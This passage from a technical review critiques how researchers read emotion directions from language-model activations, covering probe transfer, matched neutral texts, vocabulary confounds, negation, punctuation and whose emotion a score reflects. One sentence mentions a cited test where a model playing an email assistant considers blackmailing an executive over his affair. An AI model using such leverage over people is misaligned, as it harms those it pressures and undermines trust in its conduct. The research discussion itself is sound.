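Transfer gives better evidence against a pure keyword detector. A keyword detector trained on texts with emotion words would score about 0.5 on texts without them. Keeman's probes scored between 0.809 and 0.943, so they had learned something that both collections share. That shared feature could still be other vocabulary, since a crowdsourced account of a death and a vignette about one are likely to share words such as "hospital" and "funeral", even if only one mentions grief.

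In every model, probes transferred better from texts without emotion words to texts with them than in the other direction. Keeman takes this to mean that training without emotion words yields a purer emotion signal, while probes trained with the words come to depend on them. But texts with emotion words are also easier to classify, which raises the score of any reasonable probe tested on them.

A fairer comparison measures how much each probe loses relative to one trained on the collection it is tested on:

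loss = AUROC within the test collection − AUROC after transfer

For the tuned Llama 1B, the loss is 0.933 − 0.809 = 0.124 when the test texts lack emotion words and 0.999 − 0.924 = 0.075 when they contain them. Comparing these losses instead of the raw transfer scores shrinks the gap between the two directions of transfer from 11.5 points to 4.9. In the base version the gap shrinks from 10.9 points to 6.3, and in the four larger models from between 1.5 and 3.5 points to between 0.4 and 2.2. The asymmetry has the same sign in every model, so Keeman's interpretation may well be right for the small models, but little asymmetry remains to be explained in the larger ones.

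Keeman also tested whether activations group more by emotion or by collection, using the silhouette score. For one text, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other texts in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In four of the six models, activations grouped more by collection than by emotion. In the tuned Gemma, for example, the score was 0.133 for collection and 0.038 for emotion. The tuned Llama 8B and the base Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with 0.091 against 0.066 and 0.089 against 0.072.

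All of these scores are low, and the comparison is biased toward grouping by collection. With eight emotions, b is the distance to the nearest of seven other groups, while with two collections there is only one other group. The smallest of seven distances is usually smaller than a single distance, which lowers the score for grouping by emotion. Keeman attributes the grouping to the presence of emotion words, but the collections also differ in author and style.

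Activations can group weakly by emotion and still give high probe scores, because the silhouette score uses every dimension of the activation, while a probe can ignore the dimensions that reflect style. The weak grouping does mean that two texts with similar activations may express different emotions. The tuned Llama 8B was the only model in which texts with the same emotion from different collections had clearly more similar activations than texts with different emotions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, was 0.887 for texts with the same emotion and 0.780 for texts with different emotions. In the other models, the two averages differed by about 0.02 or less.

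### Matched pairs

*AIPsy-Affect* addresses some of these weaknesses by pairing every emotional text with a closely matched neutral one. Keeman provides 480 texts: 192 emotional vignettes, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 vignettes with milder emotion, and 48 vivid descriptions with no emotional stakes, such as one of a lathe cutting brass.

To make a matched neutral text, Keeman kept the characters, objects, setting, sentence structure and approximate length, and replaced whatever made the situation emotional. In one of the rage vignettes, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty. His brother has signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just below the reporting threshold, while advising him to save more for her. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. The brother co-signed the account,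 six automatic deposits have arrived over nine months, and the father checks the balance on his phone and updates a spreadsheet. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

A probe can't separate this pair by topic, family relationships or length, and neither text contains an emotion word. The vivid descriptions test whether a probe is responding to rich description, since emotional vignettes tend to be more dramatic and detailed than accounts of routine bookkeeping. If it is, it should also give a high score to the description of the lathe.

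Keeman's earlier study included a small version of this test, with 24 vivid neutral texts and the tuned Llama 1B. At layer 10, the probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. It classified none of them as emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. The probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting vividness alone. The result is weaker evidence against a vocabulary explanation, because a probe that had learned words for theft, illness and death would also give a low score to a neutral text about a lathe.

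The matched pairs don't solve the vocabulary problem either, because changing what happens in a story nearly always means changing some of the words. One version of the college fund story has withdrawals and a zero balance, and the other has deposits and a spreadsheet. The design guarantees only that a representation which separates such pairs isn't tracking emotion words, although Keeman says it must in principle be tracking the emotion.

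### Keyword-free texts can still differ in vocabulary

Keeman's own checks show this difference. Keeman scored the texts with three existing tools and compared the emotional vignettes with their neutral counterparts using a Mann–Whitney test. The test statistic U counts the pairs in which a text from the first group scores higher than a text from the second, so it converts directly into an AUROC:

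AUROC = U / (n₁ · n₂)

With 192 texts in each group, there are 36,864 pairs. For VADER, which scores sentiment with a dictionary of positive and negative words, U was 11,500.5, so the emotional text scored higher in 31% of pairs, counting ties as half.

| Tool | What it uses | AUROC, emotional vs. neutral |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Dictionary of positive and negative words | 0.69 |
| NRC lexicon | Share of words with negative associations | 0.61 |
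| Emotion classifier | A small language model that reads the whole text | 0.73 |

VADER's dictionary performs nearly as well as the language model, even though it largely ignores how words fit together. Keeman examined the strongly positive or negative words behind VADER's scores in the keyword-free texts and found no names of emotions among them. Frequent ones included "block", "wrong", "death", "died" and "approved". The vocabulary of these texts is therefore still unbalanced, even without emotion keywords.

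Keeman offers a reason not to worry about VADER's result. In six of the eight emotion categories, the typical sentiment score has the wrong sign. Vignettes about amazement score −0.45, for instance, while those about rage score slightly above zero. If emotion words had slipped into the texts, amazement should score positive and rage negative. This is a good argument against leaked emotion words, but a trained probe can use words regardless of the sign VADER gives them. VADER scores "died" as negative and "approved" as positive, so texts about deaths and texts about triumphs pull its average in different directions. A classifier trained on the vignettes could learn that both words are signs of an emotional text, if the data show that pattern.

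The third tool, an emotion classifier, shows even more clearly why existing tools make weak baselines. It named the right emotion for 82.5% of a set of texts with emotion words but for only 5.2% of the vignettes, which is worse than guessing among its seven categories. Keeman takes this as a sign that the situation reveals the presence of emotion but not its type. Yet the earlier probes told the same eight emotions apart in similar vignettes with an AUROC of at least 0.933, so information about the type was there. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, not on such vignettes. On average it gave them a probability of only 0.44 of being emotional at all, so it must often have answered "neutral", which is never correct here.

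### A baseline trained on the same texts

The probes had the advantage of training on the vignettes, and a fair baseline should have it too. The simplest option is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order:

score = b + β₁n₁ + β₂n₂ + … + βₖnₖ

Here nᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the text and βᵢ is a weight learned from the training vignettes. Unlike a dictionary, this classifier can learn that "withdrawal" predicts the label in this collection. Researchers would need to put both texts of a pair in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the classifier might learn "brother" and "college" from the rage vignette and then misclassify its neutral twin as emotional.

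With only a few hundred short texts, a classifier that averages the words' entries in the embedding table should do better than one that counts words. After seeing "died" in training, it could also respond to "funeral" in a new text.

Word counts alone can be a strong baseline. Hollowell divided the 100 story topics into two halves and, in each half, represented each of the 171 emotions by the words in its stories. For about 88% of emotions, the word profile from one half was closest to the same emotion's profile from the other half, compared with 0.6% expected from guessing. Deleting single-word emotion names made no difference. These profiles combine 600 stories per emotion, so the result doesn't imply that word counts could classify a single vignette this well.

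Embeddings also capture which emotions are alike. Hollowell built emotion directions from the embedding table of Gemma 2 27B. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Across all pairs of emotions, the similarities from the embeddings matched those from the later layer with a score of 0.88, where 1.0 is a perfect match.

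Keeman did not train a classifier on the words alone, so we don't know how accurately one would classify the vignettes. It would be surprising if word counts perfectly separated the 96 emotional texts from the 96 neutral ones, so the probes may well do better than such a classifier, though probably by much less than they beat guessing.

### What very early layers can know

Keeman's probes reached their ceiling after only three to six layers, which Keeman presents as evidence of a fast mechanism for detecting emotional significance. The arithmetic of the first layer suggests another reason for caution. At the final colon, the output of one attention head (attention units contain several) is

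a = α₁Me₁ + α₂Me₂ + … + αₙMeₙ

where eⱼ is the rescaled embedding of token j, M is a fixed matrix and αⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives. A probe with direction w turns this into

w · a = α₁(w · Me₁) + α₂(w · Me₂) + … + αₙ(w · Meₙ)

In the first layer, each token contributes a fixed score, weighted by attention. The tokens have not yet received any information from one another, so the sum is a weighted bag of words. The feed-forward unit then transforms this sum, but it still has no access to phrases such as "brother's signature on the withdrawal form". The colon can receive information about combinations of words only from the second layer onward, after the words' representations include some of their context.

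A probe could therefore score perfectly at layer 3 or 4 even if the model has combined words into short phrases and understood little about the situation. The model may also have understood the situation by then, since even a few layers can do a lot of computation. An embedding baseline could show how much the first layers add.

In Keeman's test with vivid neutral texts, the probe at layer 0 gave the texts an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional, and some scored above 0.5. Keeman calls the probe at that layer effectively a bag-of-words classifier. If layer 0 means the embeddings, as Keeman writes, these scores are puzzling, because the colon has the same embedding in every prompt and a probe that reads only the colon would have to give every text the same score. The readings may instead come from after the first layer, where Keeman's description would be roughly right.

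The average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. Keeman says the confusion is resolved in the same layers where emotion detection reaches its ceiling. In this model, however, the probe already separated the vignettes from their neutral counterparts with a perfect AUROC at layer 4, before it could reliably classify an unfamiliar, vivid text as neutral.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

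Sofroniew and colleagues ran two checks on whether the probe was only detecting emotion words. In one, they wrote 12 user messages that evoke an emotion without naming it and measured the scores at the colon before the assistant's reply. One user has forgotten their mother's birthday, and another hears someone breaking into their apartment while their phone is nearly dead. Each message generally produced a high score for the intended emotion, so the directions can respond to an emotion even when the text doesn't name it.

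Some of the messages contain strong hints, though. The one for "loving" mentions feeling "grateful", which is another of the 171 emotion words. The one for "guilty" ends with the user feeling "terrible", and the one for "angry" ends with a wish to scream. With one message per emotion, it's hard to know how much these hints contribute. Every message also raised the score for "loving", which Sofroniew and colleagues connect to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. That result is more telling because it's hard to explain as word detection, since nothing in the wording of a message about a break-in suggests love.

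The second check, the Tylenol test, changes the dose and no other words, so the change in scores can't come from emotion vocabulary.

It could still come from the number itself, if large numbers tend to appear in alarming texts. Using the same numbers in a harmless sentence would test for this. If every word contributes a fixed amount to the score, then

s(8,000 mg) − s(1,000 mg) = s(8,000 steps) − s(1,000 steps)

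because the same number replaces the same number on both sides. A direction that responds to the meaning of the sentence should give a larger difference for the medicine than for the walk.

A direction that passes the dose test contains something other than vocabulary, but it may contain vocabulary too. The mixed direction (1, 2, 0.5) from the toy model would pass, even though it gives twice as much weight to anger words as to anger. When an angrier situation moves the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), the score rises from 0 to 1. Detecting the vocabulary component requires the reverse test, in which a text contains an emotion word without the emotion.

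### Stock scenes instead of emotion words

Another way to find out what a direction responds to is to test it on ordinary documents. Hollowell applied the 171 directions from Gemma 2 27B to 47,274 documents and collected the 20 highest-scoring ones for each emotion. If the direction for "afraid" mainly detected the word "afraid", most of its top documents should contain that word. Only 148 of the 3,420 top results contained the matching emotion word, and in nine of those, the highest score fell on the word itself.

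The second figure is weaker evidence than the first. A model processes text from left to right and can store information about a word at later tokens, so a word may cause a peak that appears after it. But a direction can't respond to a word that isn't in the document, and more than 95% of the top documents didn't contain the emotion word.

Their content instead resembled that of the stories. Hollowell looked at 16 directions for fear and related emotions and found only 72 distinct peaks among their 320 top results, many of them in passages about bodily symptoms. Hollowell describes the group as "a single racing-heart detector" at the high end of the scale. Anthropic had prompted the writer to show emotions through physical sensations. Banning the emotion words may have replaced one verbal cue with another, but people who write about fear also mention racing hearts, so the model could have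 learned this connection without the stories.

The same substitution can happen with settings and objects. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, studied emotions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of directions, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

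Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, but at most 50 are active for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept, and they label each one by looking at when it is active.

Presa and Oliveira wrote 60 scenes, five for each of 12 emotions, and searched for the feature that best distinguished each emotion. To find which words each feature makes more likely, they multiplied its direction by the weights the model uses to score each possible next word. The top feature for boredom promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience". The top feature for excitement promoted "festival", "concert", "music" and "camping", and the one for confusion promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Presa and Oliveira had treated all three as emotion features in earlier work, but now consider them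 scene features. With only five scenes per emotion, a few set at festivals or on city streets would be enough to produce this result.

Texts that share a setting but differ in emotion would test this interpretation. If the excitement feature is as active on a text about a bored security guard at a festival as on one about a thrilled visitor, it represents the festival rather than excitement.

The words a feature promotes can't settle this question alone. They show the feature's direct effect on the next word, which may differ from both what activates the feature and what the model writes under steering. Presa and Oliveira found that steering with a feature that promoted "comedy" and "comedian" produced text that a panel of language models more often classified as embarrassment. Another feature promoted only vague words such as "atmospheric" and "feeling", yet the panel classified its text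 as awe in all three trials.

Directions derived from emotional stories also carry traces of particular scenes. The words most strongly promoted by the "desperate" direction include "bankrupt" in Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude and "afford" in Hollowell's study of Gemma. Most of the other top words in Claude concern desperation or urgency, so money is at most part of what the direction represents. Scoring calm texts about bank balances would test whether the topic of money alone raises the "desperate" score.

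Word frequency could be a less visible confound. "Happy" is much more common than "grief-stricken", and if one set of texts uses rarer words than another, a probe could separate them by rarity. Hollowell tested a narrower possibility, that common emotion words become readable in earlier layers of Gemma 2 27B. At each layer, Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens by how strongly an emotion's direction promotes them, then recorded the first layer where the emotion's own word ranked near the top. Word frequency explained only about 2% of the variation in that layer number across emotions with a cutoff of the top 1,000 tokens, and 7% with a cutoff of the top 100. The most common third of the emotion words became readable no earlier than the rest.

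Word frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the depth at which emotion words become readable in that model, but this result doesn't show whether frequency affects probe scores. Anthropic's method removes the main patterns in neutral text from emotion directions. Hollowell suspects that these patterns reflect properties such as word frequency and text length, but did not measure what they contain. A direct test for probes would check whether average word frequency alone can distinguish emotional texts from neutral ones.

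## What happens to the reading under negation, at punctuation, and when the emotion is someone else's?

"She is not angry" contains an emotion word but describes no anger, so it can reveal whether an anger direction responds partly to vocabulary, which tests on texts without emotion words would miss. For this sentence and three others, the table gives the scores to expect after the model has processed the whole sentence. It covers three kinds of detector: one that responds to the word "angry", one that responds to how unpleasant the described state is, and one that responds to the anger the sentence describes.

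| Sentence | Word "angry" | Unpleasantness | Described anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is angry | High | High | High |
| She is not angry | High | Low | Low |
| She is not happy | Low | Fairly high | Slightly raised |
| He said she was angry | High | High | High for her, low for him |

All three detectors give "She is angry" a high score, so it can't distinguish them. "She is not angry" separates the word detector from the other two. "She is not happy" separates a detector of unpleasantness from a detector of anger, and the last sentence raises the question of whose anger a score refers to.

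### "Not happy" does not mean "sad"

Someone described as "not happy" could be sad, angry, bored or in no particular mood. In everyday English the phrase usually suggests displeasure, and the context narrows it further. Someone who is "not happy with the price" is more likely to be annoyed than sad.

The usual way of building directions can hide this difference. If researchers use only two emotions and subtract their mean, then

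v(happy) = μ(happy) − ½ · [μ(happy) + μ(sad)] = ½ · [μ(happy) − μ(sad)] = −v(sad)

If there are only two emotions and their directions sum to zero, every drop in the happy score is an equal rise in the sad score, regardless of the text. With 171 emotions, the directions still sum to zero, but a score of −1 for "happy" means only that the other 170 scores add up to 1. Researchers have to look at those scores to find out which emotion, if any, has replaced it.

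The model may also fill in one alternative to the negated word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied factual prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For "not gas", the middle layers made the word "solid" more likely, although a liquid isn't a gas either. If models treat emotions in the same way, "not happy" could raise the sad score because the model has inferred that the person is sad, and the score would correctly reflect that inference.

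### Where "not" combines with the word

An activation can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. In "The claim that she is angry is false", the activation at "angry" is the same at every layer as in "The claim that she is angry is true", so no direction can distinguish the two sentences there. In "She is not angry", the negation comes before the emotion word, but the model still needs several layers to combine them.

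Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, processes negation, using 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at the negated phrase whether a negation came before it. The model's answer depended on attention around layer 14, which carries information about the whole negated phrase to the last token. The researchers also checked which words the output of the attention units in layers 10 to 18 made more or less likely. For over 80% of the negated prompts, the promoted words included one that fitted the negated phrase, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean". For over 30%, the suppressed words included one related to the original concept. They conclude that the model mainly builds a new concept for the negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppresses the original one.

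Before that stage, the activation may hold "not" and "angry" side by side. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that it is roughly the sum of the two, in which case a score along direction v is

v · h(not angry) ≈ v · h(angry) + v · n

where n is the contribution of "not". The second term is the same whichever word follows. On a scale of pleasantness, however, "not" has to lower the score of "happy" and raise the score of "sad", and one constant can't do both. An emotion direction may therefore give "not angry" a high anger score even though the model has registered the "not", because that information lies along a different direction. A good test has to negate pleasant words as well as unpleasant ones.

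Barenholtz reproduced much of the evidence for emotion directions with averages of fixed word vectors, which would fail such a test for the same reason. A stricter version compares "She is sad, not angry" with "She is angry, not sad". The two sentences contain the same words, so any method that ignores word order has to give them the same score.

Steering experiments also suggest that negation has its own direction. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the difference between their activations, either at the negated verb or at the final token, which was usually a period. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model translated other sentences. In Gemma 3 4B with English sentences, adding it negated the translation in 98% of cases and subtracting it removed the negation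 in 88%, counting only translations that kept the rest of the content. Random directions almost never worked.

The method worked well across early and middle layers in most of the six models. But the added vector was two to six times as large as the average difference, so the model may respond differently to an ordinary "not". Nguyen and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find single features that respond to negation at different places. In "He is not happy with the price", a feature in Gemma was active on "not", one in Llama on words in the negated context, and one in Qwen on both.

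Reading from a later layer doesn't always help. The Llama model that Zhou and colleagues studied preferred the correct answer for 95.2% of affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones. A typical mistake was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation still shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. Blocking attention to earlier tokens from a chosen layer onward raised accuracy on negated prompts to as much as 67.8%. Attention around layer 17 was particularly harmful. An emotion score at the last token could therefore be right in one layer and wrong a few layers later, because the model has attended again to the word it should have negated.

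The layers will differ between models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the strongest effects to attention in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, about the same relative depth as layer 14 of Llama. Switching off the most influential attention heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside benchmark, so the result is weak evidence for a general negation mechanism in those layers.

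### Emotion directions on negated sentences

Few studies have directly tested emotion directions on negated sentences. In the main one, Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user is feeling an emotion with messages in which the user is not feeling it. At the emotion word, the scores in early layers were similarly positive in both cases. By late layers, the score had fallen to almost zero for the negated emotion but remained clearly positive for the affirmed one.

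The same direction could also pass or fail the test depending on the token and layer at which researchers read it. Early layers already distinguished the two messages at the end of the user's statement, but only later layers did so at the colon before the assistant's reply.

When an emotion is negated, the score along its direction should be near zero, since someone who isn't angry need not feel the opposite. A direction for pleasantness should instead change sign, at least when the negated word has a clear opposite. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found this sign change in GPT-2 Small, using 27 examples such as "You never fail." The paper measured positive versus negative sentiment at the negated word, using a difference-of-means direction, and the sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 89% of the examples. The words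 it singles out, "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain", all moved from negative to positive, which a constant shift could also explain. Sentences such as "I don't like you", where the score has to move the other way, are therefore more informative.

The comparison by Sofroniew and colleagues covers only the direction for the negated emotion. It doesn't show whether "not happy" raises the score for "sad", "angry" or neither, so the third row of the grid remains unanswered. The comparison also uses only the word "not". Zhou and colleagues point out that their own results may not extend to "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody", and the same caution applies to emotion directions.

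Negation can also become part of an emotion direction. Hollowell looked at the passages in ordinary documents that scored highest for "desperate" and "surprised", and most had no relevant emotional content. Their scores peaked on words such as "don't", "didn't" and "couldn't", or on references to citations and figures. A patent for a combustion engine scored highly for both emotions. One possible reason is that stories about desperate people often mention what they could not do. If so, v · n is positive for "desperate", and "not desperate" could even score higher than "desperate". Researchers could measure v · n by comparing neutral sentences such as "The shop sells stamps" and "The shop does not sell stamps".

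### A comma can summarize a clause

High scores often fall on tokens that have no emotional meaning. Hollowell recorded the highest-scoring token for each of the 171 directions. For 90 of them (52.6%), that token was a number, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%), so the pattern is partly a general property of extreme scores.

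The most common case, with 36 directions, was a peak on the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which one of the document collections uses in place of people's names. Eight of the ten directions related to joy peaked on the same digit in the same document. This could be an artifact of how the model processes unusual placeholders, or it could be meaningful, because a name is a natural place to store information about a person's feelings.

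Tigges and colleagues showed that punctuation can play such a role. They gave Pythia 2.8B one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and kept only those that it classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Guessing gives 50%, so the shares of above-chance accuracy lost are

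38/50 = 76% for all tokens and 18/50 = 36% for commas alone.

Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy by less than one point. Commas account for nearly half of the accuracy loss, although they make up little of the text. By another measure, they account for only about a quarter of the effect. Removing the direction everywhere shrank the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect labels by 71%, while removing it at commas shrank the gap by 18%.

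A comma has the same embedding after a positive review as after a negative one, so any difference in its later activations must come from the preceding words. Tigges and colleagues used this fact to study short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. They replaced the information that attention units read from selected tokens with the information from a story with the opposite preference. They also fixed how much attention each token received, because the model might otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas.

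| Replaced tokens | Change in the model's preference for the correct word |
|---|---|
| Phrase and commas | −75% |
| Phrase only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as the words before them, and the two effects add up to the full effect. The researchers also tested a version with periods instead of commas, adding irrelevant sentences between the preference and the question. Replacing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens. The model relied more on the summary at the periods when the original words were further back.

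These experiments suggest four ways to find out whether a high emotion score at a comma is an artifact of the mark or a summary of the clause:

| Test | The mark itself raises the score | The comma holds a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Compare commas after an emotional and a matched neutral clause | Same score | Different scores |
| Replace the comma with a dash | Score disappears or changes | Similar score at the dash |
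| Remove the emotion direction only at commas | Little effect on the answer | The answer gets worse |
| Insert the comma's activation from the opposite sentence | Little effect on the answer | The answer moves toward the opposite emotion |

The two interventions need a control at other tokens. Removing the direction from an equal number of words such as "the" would show whether commas are special or the model stores the information everywhere. The two explanations can both be true, and then the comparison with the neutral clause shows how much of the score comes from context.

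### Exclamation marks

An exclamation mark, unlike a comma, is some evidence of the emotion around it. People use it more often when they are excited or angry than when they are sad, so its presence in an emotion direction doesn't necessarily mean the stories were flawed. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, the five tokens that the "sad" direction makes least likely include "!" and a token that combines it with a closing quotation mark.

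This can happen because the directions come from averages over tokens, including punctuation. Suppose exclamation marks make up a share p₁ of the tokens in excited stories and p₂ in sad ones. Even if the other tokens were the same on average in both sets, the two averages would differ by

(p₁ − p₂) · [h(!) − h(other)]

where h(!) is the average activation at an exclamation mark and h(other) is the average at all other tokens. With shares of 4% and 0.5%, the difference is 3.5% of the gap between the two kinds of token. That sounds small, but the averages for different emotions may not be far apart either. Researchers could leave punctuation out of the averages and check whether the direction changes.

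A direction that makes exclamation marks less likely as the next token doesn't necessarily give a low score to text that contains them. Researchers could test the reading by scoring "My dog died this morning" and "The bus leaves at nine", each with a period and then with an exclamation mark. If the sad score falls by the same amount for both sentences, the drop comes from the mark. The same problem affects steering. A classifier may judge steered text to be sadder only because it has fewer exclamation marks, so it should also score a copy with the exclamation marks changed to periods.

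In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts, a user writes a gushing message full of exclamation marks, and the assistant answers warmly but more evenly. The "happy" score is high for both, while the "calm" score is close to zero for the user and high for the assistant. Either the words or the punctuation alone could explain the difference in calm.

### Which token to read

Studies read emotion at different tokens, and the choice affects what they measure. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* averages the activations of all tokens in the text. For "She is not angry.", one fifth of the average comes from "angry", and some of the rest comes from earlier tokens, which the model processes before it has seen that word. Averaging over a long story reduces the influence of any single word but includes every character and every change of mood.

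At the last token before an answer, the reading reflects more of what the model is about to write. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) prompted a model to respond to the same events with each of six emotions and recorded the activations at the last token. That token was identical in all six conditions, so the activations overlapped in the first layers. They began to form separate groups for the six emotions at layer 9. These groups reflect the emotion the model was about to express, not one it had recognized in the event.

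Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion scores at the punctuation ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant" in eight conversations where they expected the reply's emotion to differ from the user's. They compared these with the scores over the first 20 tokens of the model's actual reply. The correlation was 0.59 for the punctuation and 0.87 for the colon. The colon is therefore better for predicting the tone of the reply, but worse for finding out how the user feels. The "loving" score rose there in all eight conversations, including one in which the user complained about a useless response.

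Neutral text can also carry emotion from earlier text. In another test, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately and then describes the same anniversary party. The "happy" score on the party description was nearly the same in both versions at early layers but differed substantially at late layers, so a late-layer reading there reflects the marriage as well as the party.

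### Whose emotion is it?

In "He said she was angry", the anger belongs only to her, not to him or the narrator. To test whether emotion directions distinguish whose emotion it is, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers to both again. At a later "her", for instance, the score for that woman's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model can therefore retrieve an emotion when the text returns to the person who feels it.

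The last row of the grid needs the same kind of continuation, because a score at the word "angry" can't show whose anger it is. After "He said she was angry", researchers could add "Then she left" or "Then he left" and read the anger score at the added pronoun. They should also test "She said he was angry", since one pronoun might score higher regardless of who is angry.

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a user and an assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each speaker's turns, they built one set of directions for the user's emotion and another for the assistant's. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and the directions for the other speaker's emotion also resembled each other. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's.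 The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The model therefore seems to use one set of directions for the present speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, whoever they are. The directions from the original stories are closer to the set for the present speaker, so they can give a low anger score on the assistant's turn even if the model still represents the user's anger along the other set.

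A high score on the assistant's turn doesn't show that the emotion is the assistant's, either. The assistant may be quoting someone, writing fiction or describing a dangerous situation. The "terrified" score in the Tylenol test, for example, matched neither the user's cheerful mood nor a reply from the assistant. In another test, the model plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair. The "desperate" score rises sharply when the model reads his plea to keep the affair secret, and is high again later when the assistant considers blackmailing him. An average over the whole transcript would combine his desperation with whatever the later scores represent.

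The original directions follow the emotion relevant at each token, so high scores across many tokens don't establish a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe for a speaker's underlying emotion, whether or not the speaker was showing it. They used dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions, 82.6% when the speaker was discussing other people, and 38.6% when the topic was neutral.

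These promising results did not hold for ordinary documents, where the probe's scores were very low overall and the highest-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would share. A lasting emotional state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model could look up the relevant emotion in earlier tokens whenever it needs it. A "desperate" score on one of the assistant's tokens is therefore evidence that desperation matters to the text at that point, but it doesn't show that the assistant has been desperate throughout the conversation.

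## What else gets into a direction built by contrasting two sets of texts?

Quirks of a text collection can end up in an emotion direction because subtracting averages keeps every average difference between the two sets, whatever its cause. Suppose that each property of a text shifts the activation by a fixed amount:

h ≈ h₀ + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₖdₖ

Here h₀ is a constant, xⱼ is how much of property j the text has, and dⱼ is the direction in which that property moves the activation. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

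Δμ ≈ Δx₁d₁ + Δx₂d₂ + … + Δxₖdₖ

where Δxⱼ is the average amount of property j in the emotional texts minus the average in the comparison texts. Emotion is one of these properties. Others are topic, length, style, the choice of narrator, the person or model that wrote the text, and the format of the prompt around it. If 60% of the angry texts and 40% of the calm ones have a first-person narrator, the "anger" direction contains 0.2 times the narrator direction.

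A property drops out of the direction only if its average is the same in both sets. Even a small imbalance can matter, because its contribution is proportional to the length of dⱼ. A 2% imbalance in a property that moves activations by 100 units adds more to the direction than a complete contrast in a property that moves them by one unit.

Anthropic's design balances author and topic across emotions, but it doesn't control for habits the author shows only when writing about one emotion, such as giving nervous characters sweaty palms. Hollowell, who ran stories written by Claude through Gemma, therefore limits the conclusions to emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

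### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to remove the remaining imbalances afterward. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and computed the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it. They kept just enough components to cover 50% of the variance and subtracted the part of each emotion direction that lay along them:

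ṽ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the kept components. If neutral text contains no emotion, whatever varies most in it should be something else, such as topic or format. Because

ṽ · h = v · (h − UUᵀh)

cleaning the direction has the same effect on the scores as cleaning every activation.

The method can only remove a property that varies a lot in the neutral texts. In the toy model, the "anger" direction was (1, 2, 0.5), with components for anger, anger words and topic. Neutral texts differ in topic but contain neither anger nor anger words, so the method turns the direction into (1, 2, 0). The calm text with the word "furious" still scores higher than the angry text without anger words. Mentions of racing hearts and sweaty palms are also rare in neutral dialogues, so the method probably doesn't remove them either.

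In Claude, the procedure smoothed out some of the fluctuation in scores from token to token, but the main findings were the same without it. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that each direction was usually most active in the parts of the training stories where a character expressed the emotion or the reader could infer it. This makes it less likely that the directions track a confound spread evenly over a story, such as its narrator. The check can't separate the emotion from a confound that appears in the same places, and some of the dataset confounds they expect to remain may be of this kind.

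### A single component with 99% of the variance

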